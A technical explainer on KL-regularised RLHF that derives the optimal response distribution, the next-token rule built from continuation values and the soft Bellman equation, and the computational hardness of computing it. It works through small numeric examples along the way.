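# How a next-token policy follows from the RLHF distribution over whole responses, and what it costs to compute

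## The distribution over whole responses that RLHF aims at

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its responses better match what people prefer. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, fit a scoring model to those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Training usually also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the training problem has an exact closed-form solution, which is a probability distribution over complete responses. Because language models generate text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, computation is needed to turn this distribution into a rule for choosing the next token.

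### Tokens, rewards and KL divergence

The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes language models as estimates of the probability distribution over token sequences, and the dominant kind builds that distribution one token at a time. The network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Multiplying these along a response y of T tokens to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response:

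π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_T|x, y_{1:T−1})

Here y_{1:t} is the prefix, the first t tokens. It is easy to sample a response from such a model and to compute the probability of a finished one. The base model, π_ref, is the model before any reward-based adjustment. It may already have been fine-tuned in other ways. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), for example, it has gone through supervised fine-tuning on high-quality examples. The distribution being adjusted is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

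The reward comes from a second network. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard procedure: the base model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, then connects the choices to a hidden score r:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = exp(r(x, y_1)) / [exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2))]

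The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and about 88% if it is 2, while equal scores give each response a 50% chance. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the constant can't be determined from the comparisons. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the labellers compared finished responses, the scores are for finished responses.

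The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution p is from another distribution q:

KL(p || q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL(p || q) is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. If p is q restricted to a subset of responses that holds a share s of q's probability, then KL(p || q) = log(1/s). The divergence is therefore 0.69 if the restriction discards half of q's probability and 2.3 if it discards nine tenths.

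### The objective and its optimum

For a fixed prompt (left out of the notation from here on where it does no work), KL-regularised RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes departures from the base model, with strength β > 0.

The optimum takes three steps. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one average:

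J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now let φ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), so that r(y) = β log φ(y). Call φ the tilt. The reward then moves inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) φ(y)) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the products π_ref(y) φ(y) don't generally add up to one. Their sum is the normalising constant, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) φ(y), and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the target distribution:

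π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting Z π*(y) for π_ref(y) φ(y) leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, provided that Z is finite and π may be any distribution.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of a Lagrangian to zero and solving for π(y). The rewriting above also gives the exact shortfall of every other policy, β KL(π || π*).

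A toy case with three possible responses shows the formula at work.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Tilt at β = 1 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.279 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.379 | 0.052 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.343 | 0.946 |

At β = 1 the normalising constant is 0.60 + 0.82 + 0.74 ≈ 2.15, so the highest achievable J is log 2.15 ≈ 0.77. The base model's J is 0.50. A policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its KL penalty is log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, so its J is about −0.30, lower than the base model's.

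With three responses, Z is a short sum. For a real language model, it is a sum over every response the model could give, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use directly. Z cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so we can compare them without computing it. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt also leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies every tilt and Z by the same factor. The ambiguity that Bradley-Terry leaves in the reward therefore doesn't affect π*.

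Notation varies between papers. In this report, β multiplies the penalty and the tilt is exp(r/β), so a smaller β weakens the penalty and gives the reward more influence. Several papers write exp(βr) instead, so a larger β gives the reward more influence. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) does this, although it calls β the regularisation strength. Its β is 1/β in this report's notation, so 0.1 in one convention is 10 in the other. Other papers use a different letter for this report's β, such as τ in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025).

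The optimal distribution depends on the direction of the KL term. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also consider the case where the arguments are swapped, so that the penalty is β KL(π_ref || π). The optimum is then β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a different family of distributions, with no exponential. They also point out that some training code may have estimated this swapped penalty by accident.

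### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

Like Bayes' rule, the formula for π* multiplies an old distribution by a factor and divides by a constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, which gives the probability of each response before any preferences are considered. The reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the base model updated to account for that evidence.

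To make this exact they introduce a yes-or-no event O, roughly "this response is optimal", and let its probability given a response y be exp(r(y)/β). (Their derivation sets β = 1, which amounts to measuring the reward in units of β.) Bayes' rule gives

P(y | O) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / P(O)

and P(O), the chance that a random response from the base model passes, is Z. The clearest case is a hard constraint. If the tilt is 1 for responses without a curse word and 0 for the rest, π* is the base model conditioned on not cursing, and the remaining responses keep their relative probabilities.

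The Bayesian reading treats each response's tilt as a probability, which can't exceed one, so no reward can be positive. If the highest reward is finite, subtracting it from every reward meets this condition without changing π*, but this requires knowing the highest reward. Zhao and colleagues observe that finding the largest tilt and dividing by it is equivalent to being able to run rejection sampling, which draws complete responses from the base model and keeps each with probability proportional to its tilt. The Bayesian reading helps explain π* but doesn't make sampling from it easier.

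The Bayesian view explains the KL penalty. Since KL(π || π*) can't be negative, J(π)/β is at most log Z, the log-probability of the evidence. Raising a lower bound of this kind is called variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that one can't compute. On this view the KL term is an essential part of the problem rather than a patch on reward maximisation, because without it there would be no posterior to approximate. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not yet predict the result of an earlier experiment, which found that average reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model during training.

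### How far the penalty prevents collapse

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and good exploration. In practice, the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive, and they list reports of this from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They argue that a full distribution is useful even when a user needs only one summary, because it also carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor.

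The logarithm in the penalty works against collapse. When a little probability is added to a response, the gain in J per unit added is r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1), before subtracting the loss from taking that probability from other responses. As π(y) shrinks towards zero, this gain grows without limit, however low the reward. The optimum therefore gives some probability to every response the base model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states formally that if the base policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimum, which therefore can't be deterministic.

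"Some probability" can be very little, however. From the formula for π*,

log( π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) ) = log( π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2) ) + ( r(y_1) − r(y_2) ) / β

GX-Chen and colleagues apply this to ordinary training values. For two responses to which the base model gives equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward one more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. The target distribution itself is therefore collapsed by any practical standard, even if nothing goes wrong in training.

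When every correct answer to a maths problem scores 1, the last term is zero and correct answers keep the probability ratios they had under the base model, whatever β is, so a rare correct solution stays rare relative to a common one. When the response with the higher reward has the lower base probability, β determines which is more likely. In one of their simulations, the two good regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and base log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95, so the crossover should occur at β ≈ 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The optimum did switch from the more common region to the higher-reward one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

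*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that maximising expected reward pushes towards collapse, and that the KL term only counteracts this, so it needs careful tuning. Any β > 0 preserves diversity, as is commonly claimed, but only in the weak sense that no response's probability falls to zero. When β is not small compared with the reward gaps between good responses, the penalty also preserves diversity that users would notice.

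Rafailov and colleagues give another reason for the penalty. The reward model learned from responses like the base model's, and its scores become unreliable on responses that are very different.

### The ideal optimum and the trained model

π* is the best of all possible distributions. Training produces something else: a network with particular weights, π_θ, which approximates π* more or less well. Korbak and colleagues point out that π* may lie outside the set of distributions that any such network can represent. They separate two ways for RLHF to fail. The target may be wrong, because the reward misses what people care about; in two RLHF projects they cite, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Or the target may be fine and the approximation bad.

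The second failure can go unnoticed because J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*), so J falls below its maximum by only β times the divergence from the target. At β = 0.001, a large divergence of 10 lowers J by 0.01 units of reward, which would barely show on a reward curve. Measuring the divergence directly, as Zhao and colleagues propose, requires an estimate of log Z.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what causes narrow outputs. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes them to the direction of the KL penalty. KL(π || π_ref) penalizes a policy for producing what the base model finds unlikely, but not for leaving out things the base model would have produced, so training can settle on a few "shortcut" modes. The penalty for doing so is small when β is small. By the log(1/s) rule, keeping to responses that hold a tenth of the base model's probability incurs a penalty of 2.3β. GX-Chen and colleagues counter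 this kind of argument by saying that a sufficiently flexible model can match a target with many modes under either direction of KL, and that π* itself is often already narrow. Both explanations can apply to the same training run, and narrow outputs alone don't show which one does.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for a target with two modes, the right mixture minimises KL(π || target). But if the current model gives one mode little weight, a training batch may by chance contain no example of it, and that update proceeds as if the mode did not exist. With a weight of 1% and batches of 64, this would happen in just over half of all batches.

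### Complete responses, single tokens

The formula is exact despite these difficulties. Anyone with the base model, the reward model and β can compute the exact ratio of two finished responses' probabilities under π*.

Writing a response is harder because it requires π*(y_{t+1} | x, y_{1:t}), the target's probability for the next token given a prefix, and neither the base model nor the reward model computes it. Suppose the prompt asks for a film review and the prefix so far is "The plot was not". The next token might lead to a complaint or to praise, but the reward model was trained on complete reviews and can't score the text until it ends. The base model gives a probability for each next token, but without accounting for the reward. Zhao and colleagues call the target non-causal because a token's probability under π* depends on the text that comes after it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang,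 Suri and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that act over many steps, describes exact sampling from π* as intractable even with full access to the underlying model.

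## Deriving the next-token distribution by summing over continuations

Getting from probabilities of finished responses to a next-token probability takes only the definition of conditional probability and some cancelling. As Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write it, the probability of a token given the prefix before it is the probability of the longer prefix divided by the probability of the shorter one. The probability of a prefix is the total probability of all the complete responses that begin with it. So

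π*(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) = Σ_{y_{t+1:T}} π*(y) / Σ_{y_{t:T}} π*(y)

The numerator sums over every response that starts with y_{1:t}, and the denominator sums over every response that starts with y_{1:t−1}, whatever token is in position t.

### From two sums to one ratio

Start with the numerator and substitute π*(y) = π_ref(y) φ(y) / Z. All the responses in the sum share their first t tokens, so the base probability of the prefix is a common factor and comes out in front:

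Σ_{y_{t+1:T}} π*(y) = (1/Z) · π_ref(y_{1:t}) · Σ_{y_{t+1:T}} π_ref(y_{t+1:T} | y_{1:t}) φ(y)

The sum that remains is the continuation value of the prefix:

V(y_{1:t}) = Σ_{y_{t+1:T}} π_ref(y_{t+1:T} | y_{1:t}) φ(y)

V is the average tilt of the responses the base model would produce if it completed the same prefix a great many times.

The numerator is therefore π_ref(y_{1:t}) V(y_{1:t}) / Z, and the denominator is the same expression with t−1 in place of t. Z cancels. The ratio of the two base prefix probabilities is just the base model's next-token probability, which leaves

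π*(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) = π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) · V(y_{1:t}) / V(y_{1:t−1})

The target probability of a token is the base model's probability multiplied by the ratio of the average tilt of responses that continue the prefix with that token to the average tilt of all responses that continue the prefix. A token therefore gains probability if the responses it leads to have a higher average tilt than the prefix's responses overall.

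At the end of a response there is nothing left to average, so V(y) = φ(y). Before the first token the average runs over all responses, so V of the empty prefix is Z. When we multiply the rule across all positions, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving π_ref(y) φ(y) / Z, which is π*. Sampling token by token with this rule therefore draws from π* exactly. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same factorisation and notes that it requires a value at every prefix, which a score for the finished response doesn't provide.

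Zhao and colleagues derive the same quantity and call it the "optimal twist function", which they define only up to a constant. A twist function is an approximation to V that takes little compute. The constant doesn't affect the choice of next token, because any factor shared by all the candidate tokens cancels when their probabilities are scaled to add up to one. An approximation therefore only has to get the candidates' values right relative to each other.

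The Bayesian interpretation of π* also applies to the next-token policy. If no reward is positive, V(y_{1:t}) is the probability that a response counts as "optimal" given that it starts with y_{1:t} and the base model writes the rest. The next-token rule is then Bayes' rule applied to a single token. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) interprets the logarithm of V(y_{1:t}) / V(y_{1:t−1}) as the change in the log-probability of success from appending y_t.

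### The recursion and the soft Bellman equation

The next-token probabilities must add up to one. Summing the rule over all tokens a that could follow a prefix gives

V(y_{1:t}) = Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{1:t}) V(y_{1:t}, a)

The value V of a prefix is the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by their probabilities under the base model. We can therefore compute V backwards, from the tilts of finished responses to Z. This recursion is exact, but each step requires the values of all the one-token extensions, so it rearranges the sum over continuations without reducing the number of terms.

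Most papers on reinforcement learning work with the logarithm. Write S = β log V for the soft value, which has the same units as the reward. Then

S(y_{1:t}) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{1:t}) exp( S(y_{1:t}, a) / β )

and the next-token rule becomes

β log( π*(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ) = S(y_{1:t}) − S(y_{1:t−1})

In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations one step later. The ordinary version for an optimal policy takes the maximum over actions. This one is called "soft" because it replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is a smoothed maximum.

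Papers write this equation in different ways. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) adds β log π_ref(a | prefix) to each token's value and then sums the exponentials without weights, which multiplies out to the weighted sum above. It also sets the value of a finished response to zero because it counts only rewards still to come, whereas here that value equals the reward. The two conventions agree for unfinished prefixes.

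*PITA* (2025) derives the same policy by backward induction. It starts at the last token, finds the distribution that maximises reward minus penalty there, and works backwards. The derivation does not involve conditioning or whole responses, but its result is the same as taking conditionals of π*. For ordinary text generation, planning backwards and summing over continuations are the same calculation.

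### A two-token example

In this example, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, every response is exactly two tokens long, and β = 1. Under the base model, the first token is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After A, the second token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After B, each token has probability 0.5. The response BB has reward ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and every other response has reward 0.

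| Response | Base probability | Tilt | Base × tilt | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.400 |
| AB | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.044 |
| BA | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| BB | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.500 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.8. The recursion gets there in two steps:

V(A) = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 1 = 1

V(B) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 9 = 5

Z = 0.8 · V(A) + 0.2 · V(B) = 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8

The first token is then A with probability 0.8 · 1/1.8 = 0.444 and B with probability 0.2 · 5/1.8 = 0.556. After B, the second token is B with probability 0.5 · 9/5 = 0.9. The product 0.556 · 0.9 is 0.5, which matches the table.

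The probability that the first token is B rises from 0.2 to 0.556, even though no reward arrives until the second token and half of the base model's continuations from B never earn any. It rises because V(B) already accounts for the possible continuations. A becomes less likely for the same reason, although nothing about the responses that start with A has changed. Once the model has written A, it continues exactly as the base model would, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, because both continuations have the same tilt.

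The shift is larger when β is smaller. At β = 2, the tilt of BB is 3, V(B) is 2, and the first token is B with probability 0.333. At β = 0.5, the tilt is 81, V(B) is 41, and the probability is 0.911.

### What the continuation value measures

It is tempting to read V as a forecast of the reward. The expected reward after B is 0.5 · 2.20 = 1.10 and the best reachable reward is 2.20, while the soft value is ln 5 = 1.61. Putting either of the other two quantities in its place gives a different policy:

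| Quantity used as the value of a prefix | Weight for A | Weight for B | Probability that the first token is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(expected reward / β) | 1 | 3 | 0.429 |
| V, the average tilt | 1 | 5 | 0.556 |
| exp(best reachable reward / β) | 1 | 9 | 0.692 |

Expected reward is too low here because it assumes the base model chooses the second token, while the target policy is more likely than the base model to choose B again. The maximum reachable reward is too high because it ignores the penalty for departing from the base model. Cohen and colleagues show that the soft value lies between the two, approaching the expected reward when β is large and the maximum when β is small. After B, the soft value is 1.16 at β = 10 and 2.13 at β = 0.1. All three values are equal only if every continuation of the prefix earns the same reward, as after A.

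The soft value β log V(y_{1:t}) is exactly the highest expected reward minus KL penalty still achievable from the prefix y_{1:t}. This follows from treating the prompt plus the prefix as a new prompt, because the best achievable J for a prompt is β log Z. After B, the optimal second-token distribution (0.1 and 0.9) has expected reward 1.98 and a penalty of 0.37, and the difference is 1.61. For a single continuation with reward R and base probability p, V is at least p · exp(R/β), so the soft value is at least R − β log(1/p). This bound falls as p shrinks, so a high-reward continuation adds less to the soft value when it is very improbable.

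The average in V is over the base model's continuations, even though the policy that uses V continues differently. Averaging the tilts over the target's own continuations would count the reward twice and give 8.2 for B instead of 5. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) attributes this role of the base model to the KL penalty. Because the average uses the base model, anyone who can sample from that model and score the results can estimate V for a prefix without already having the optimal policy.

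The differences in S also split the final score among the tokens. For BB, the first B accounts for 1.02 and the second for 0.59. Their sum, 1.61, is the reward of 2.20 minus β log Z = 0.59. The first token gets the larger share even though the reward comes after the second. This split depends on the base model as well as the reward. If the base model followed B with another B nine times in ten, V(B) would be 8.2 and almost all the credit would go to the first token. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) warns that a verdict on a finished response doesn't by itself determine how to divide the reward among tokens, and that an arbitrary scoring model need not follow these equations.

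A next-token distribution can express any amount of lookahead, so committing to each token before writing the next doesn't rule out planning. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes a one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and energy-based models, which score a whole sequence and normalise over all sequences. The paper identifies this correspondence as a special case of the soft Bellman equation. A trained network may still only approximate the next-token distribution that has this lookahead.

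### What the derivation assumes

The tilt so far depends on one reward for the finished response, but it needs only a small change to handle rewards for individual tokens. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, study a reward that is a sum over tokens. They multiply the base probability of a token by two factors, one for the token's own reward and a "future correction" for everything after it. The correction is an average over continuations, like V, but it excludes the rewards already earned. In general, leaving it out is exact only at the last token, and they note that computing it exactly is as intractable as computing Z. With a single reward at the end, only the correction changes the base probabilities before the last token.

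The sums must also be finite. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, notes that Z may not exist if responses can be arbitrarily long, without an assumption such as a reward that decays with length. Suppose the base model stops with probability 1/2 after each token and the reward is c per token. Responses of length n then contribute (exp(c/β)/2)^n to Z, and the total is infinite once c reaches 0.69β. At β = 0.1, this happens at a reward of about 0.07 per token. Malladi cites evidence that some reward models do score responses roughly in proportion to their length, so the problem isn't purely theoretical. Z is finite if responses have a maximum length. It is also finite if the reward has an upper limit, because Z can't exceed the largest tilt. A special end token marks where a response shorter than the maximum stops, and V at that point is the tilt of the response.

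The third assumption is easy to overlook because plain text generation always satisfies it. Appending a token to a prefix has one possible result, the longer prefix, so in reinforcement learning terms the transitions are deterministic. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) remarks that they stay deterministic with any tool that introduces no randomness. A calculator that always returns the same answer to the same query is one such tool. A search engine whose results vary, or a person in a conversation, violates the assumption.

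### When an environment replies in between

An agent's record of a task alternates between its own tokens and replies from outside. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) sets out the usual bookkeeping: the replies enter the context that the model reads, but the policy assigns them no probability, because the environment produces them. One could still write down a target for the whole record, multiplying its probability by exp(r/β) and normalising. The derivation above then goes through line by line, and the rule it gives applies to the replies as well. A reply o after history h, with true probability p(o | h), gets the probability

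p(o | h) · V(h, o) / V(h)

The target has tilted the environment's behaviour towards good outcomes, and the agent has no way to bring that about.

Suppose that in the two-token example the model chooses only the first token, and an outside system supplies the second with the same probabilities as before. Tilting whole records still gives a first token of B probability 0.556, but this assumes that the system will then reply B nine times in ten, when it will actually do so five times in ten. If the penalty applies only to the model's own choice, the value of choosing B is the expected reward of 1.10, which would be the wrong value if the model also wrote the second token. The correct probability of choosing B is then 0.429.

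The gap can be much larger. Suppose the reward of BA is −10 instead of 0. When whole records are tilted, V(B) drops only from 5 to 4.5, because exp(−10) is tiny compared with 9, and the agent still chooses B with probability 0.53. With the environment held fixed, the expected reward after B is −3.9, and the correct probability of choosing B is about 0.005. If the model wrote the second token itself, 0.53 would be correct, since it could avoid BA.

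*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) attributes this risk-seeking behaviour to conditioning both the actions and the environment's dynamics on success. Levine's correction fixes the environment's probabilities at their true values and optimises only the policy. The value just before a reply then changes from β log E[exp(S(h, o)/β)], in which one very good reply can outweigh many likely and terrible ones, to E[S(h, o)]. Both expectations are over the environment's true distribution of replies.

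Korbak, commenting online on Levine's derivation, calls the effect an "optimism bias" and says the agent assumes that an optimal next state will always occur, however unlikely it is. Levine says more cautiously that the agent assumes limited influence over its environment and incurs a penalty for using it. Which description fits better depends on the rewards. Levine's fits the first version of the example, where the implied chance of the good reply is 0.9, and Korbak's fits the second, where it is above 0.9999.

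Levine's correction also keeps the distribution of starting states fixed. RLHF as defined here already does this for prompts, because Z(x) normalises separately for each prompt. A single constant for all prompts and responses together would shift the distribution of prompts towards those that are easy to answer well.

For agents, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* derives the corrected version turn by turn. The method solves the last turn first, averages the resulting value over the possible observations, and uses that average as the reward for the previous turn. Within a turn, each token the model chooses fully determines the next context, so the next-token rule still holds, except that the expected soft value after the reply replaces the final reward.

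## When the sum is exponential and when it is not

With T − t positions left, the continuation value V of a prefix is a sum of |vocabulary|^(T−t) terms. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 remaining positions, that is about 10^94 terms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The rest of the next-token rule takes little computation. As Rashid and colleagues point out, making the candidates' probabilities add up to one takes a single sum over the vocabulary.

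A sum with many terms can still be easy to compute. The base probabilities of all the continuations of a prefix also form a sum with 10^94 terms, and it always equals 1. If every response has a reward of 3, V is exp(3/β) for every prefix, with no need to add up the terms. The number of terms determines only how long it takes to add them one by one. The difficulty of the problem depends on whether the terms have a pattern that allows a shortcut, and on how accurate the answer has to be.

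### Counting solutions with next-token probabilities

For some rewards, nobody knows a shortcut. Suppose every response is a string of n bits, the base model makes all 2^n strings equally likely, and the reward is 1 if the bits satisfy a given Boolean formula and 0 otherwise. (A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and each bit sets one variable.) If k strings satisfy the formula, then

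Z = 1 + (k / 2^n) · (exp(1/β) − 1)

Anyone who knows Z can therefore work out k. Checking whether one string satisfies the formula is quick, but deciding whether any string does is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n). Counting the satisfying strings is at least as hard, because the count also shows whether there are any.

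Exact next-token probabilities are no easier to get than Z. Multiplying them along any single response y gives π*(y), and rearranging the formula for the target distribution gives

Z = π_ref(y) φ(y) / π*(y)

So n next-token probabilities, all taken along one response, reveal how many solutions the formula has.

Five of the 8 possible strings satisfy the formula "(A or B) and (A or C)". With β ≈ 0.455, the tilt of a solution is 9. If A is true, every continuation is a solution, so V = 9. If A is false, only one continuation in four is a solution, so V = 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 9 = 3. These average to Z = 6. The target makes A true with probability 0.5 · 9/6 = 0.75, and after that B and C are fair coin flips, so the response "true, true, true" has probability 0.1875. That probability alone is enough to recover Z = 0.125 · 9 / 0.1875 = 6, and from Z the number of solutions, k = 8 · (6 − 1)/(9 − 1)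 = 5.

This argument relies on exact probabilities. With 100 variables and the same β, a single solution changes Z by about 6 × 10^−30, which is too little to notice when sampling from π*. V is easy to approximate here because it always lies between 1 and 9, so the average tilt of a thousand random continuations estimates it with a standard error of at most about 4%. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that in some settings the exact value is intractable while an approximate one is not.

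The difficulty returns when β shrinks as the responses get longer. Suppose the tilt of a solution is 4^n. One solution then contributes 2^n to Z, while the non-solutions together contribute at most 1. Even a crude approximation of Z is then enough to tell whether the formula has a solution, and if it has one, a sample from π* is almost certain to be a solution. For 100 variables, this tilt corresponds to β ≈ 0.007, which is larger than the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues use as an ordinary training value.

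### What a fixed-size network cannot compute

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove that, under a standard assumption, a trained network cannot in general learn to produce the right next-token probabilities without doing the sum each time. They consider strings made of an encoded formula followed by one of its solutions, and give each string x the weight (1/3)^(|x|+1), where |x| is its length. This target has the same form as π*. The weight is the probability of the string under a base model that picks 0, 1 or "end" with probability 1/3 each at every step, and the tilt is 1 for valid strings and 0 for all others.

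Scoring a finished string only requires checking the solution, but a model that could quickly compute the probability that the next bit after a formula is 1 could be used to solve SAT quickly. Lin and colleagues show this by turning any formula into a related one that always has a solution, and has one starting with 1 exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. A rough answer would be enough, because the probability is positive if the original formula is satisfiable and zero if it isn't. They also prove a version in which every string has positive probability and the model may use random guesses and only has to come within a constant factor of the right answer.

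The theorem allows any parameter values, including ones that no training run could find. It assumes that NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time even with the help of a polynomial-size set of stored values, which most complexity theorists believe. Under that assumption, the number of parameters has to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. A transformer of fixed size does a polynomial amount of work per token, so for some rewards no such network can match the next-token probabilities of π* at every length.

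This result covers only one specially built distribution, as strings grow without limit. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether most easily checked languages cause the same difficulty, and the result doesn't show that the sum is hard to compute for a 500-token film review. But it does mean that a bigger model isn't guaranteed to learn to compute the sum, even with unlimited data.

One way to avoid this problem is to let the model write extra text before its answer. Writing an assignment and then a formula it satisfies is easy, but writing the formula first means having to solve it to find the assignment. Lin and colleagues show that next-token models that write hidden text of this kind before the visible text can produce distributions that ordinary ones can't. Each token still takes little computation, but the probability of a visible answer is now a sum over all the hidden text that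 could have led to it, and computing that sum can again take more than polynomial time.

Another option is to keep the product of base model and tilt without converting it into next-token probabilities. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) call this a residual energy-based model, where the energy corresponds to −r/β. Lin and colleagues trained such models on three text datasets with two kinds of network. In every setting, the adjusted model predicted held-out text slightly but significantly better than its base model. However, sampling from the product is still hard.

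### Where the difficulty comes from

The difficulty doesn't always come from the reward. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study an easier task than sampling from π*, which is to produce just one string that satisfies a constraint and that the base model could have produced. They show that even this can be intractable, for two separate reasons.

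One construction uses a trivial base model that can produce any string of bits. Each bit determines whether to include one of D given weights, and the chosen weights must add up to exactly c. Finding such a selection is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, although checking a proposed selection only takes addition.

In the other construction, the constraint is only that the number of ones must be even. The base model picks the first D − 1 of D bits by fair coin flips. It then chooses the last bit to make the total odd, unless the first D − 1 bits match a secret string, in which case it makes the total even. The only valid response the model can produce therefore starts with the secret string, and every other query rules out at most one candidate for that string. An algorithm that can only query the model needs on the order of 2^(D−1) calls.

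The parity result applies only to algorithms that treat the base model as a black box, since an engineer who could read the secret string out of the model's code would not need to search for it. Botta and colleagues think the obstacle is plausible in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on unusual text, which long responses are more likely to contain. Their result also shows that a simple constraint does not guarantee a simple sum, because the base model has to be simple too.

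### When there is a shortcut

V can be computed efficiently when a small summary of the prefix contains everything that matters for the rest of the response. Three cases with uniform base models have short formulas. The first two come from Rohatgi and colleagues and use T for the length.

| Possible tokens | Tilt of a finished response | V after t tokens (t < T) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 if it contains no c, otherwise 0 | (2/3)^(T−t) if there is no c so far, otherwise 0 |
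| 0, 1 | exp(number of ones) | ((1 + e)/2)^(T−t) · exp(number of ones so far) |
| 0, 1 | 1 if the number of ones is even, otherwise 0 | 1/2 |

In the exp(number of ones) case, the reward is a sum over tokens, so the tilt is a product with one factor per token. Summing this product over all continuations gives a product of small sums, one for each remaining bit. Each remaining bit contributes an average factor of (1 + e)/2 ≈ 1.86, whatever the other bits are. With 20 bits left, 20 multiplications replace a sum of about a million terms. Under the target distribution, each bit is 1 with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73, independently of the others.

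The shortcut fails for a real language model even if the reward is additive, because the probability of each later token depends on all the text before it. The average factor for position 300, for example, depends on the tokens in positions 1 to 299.

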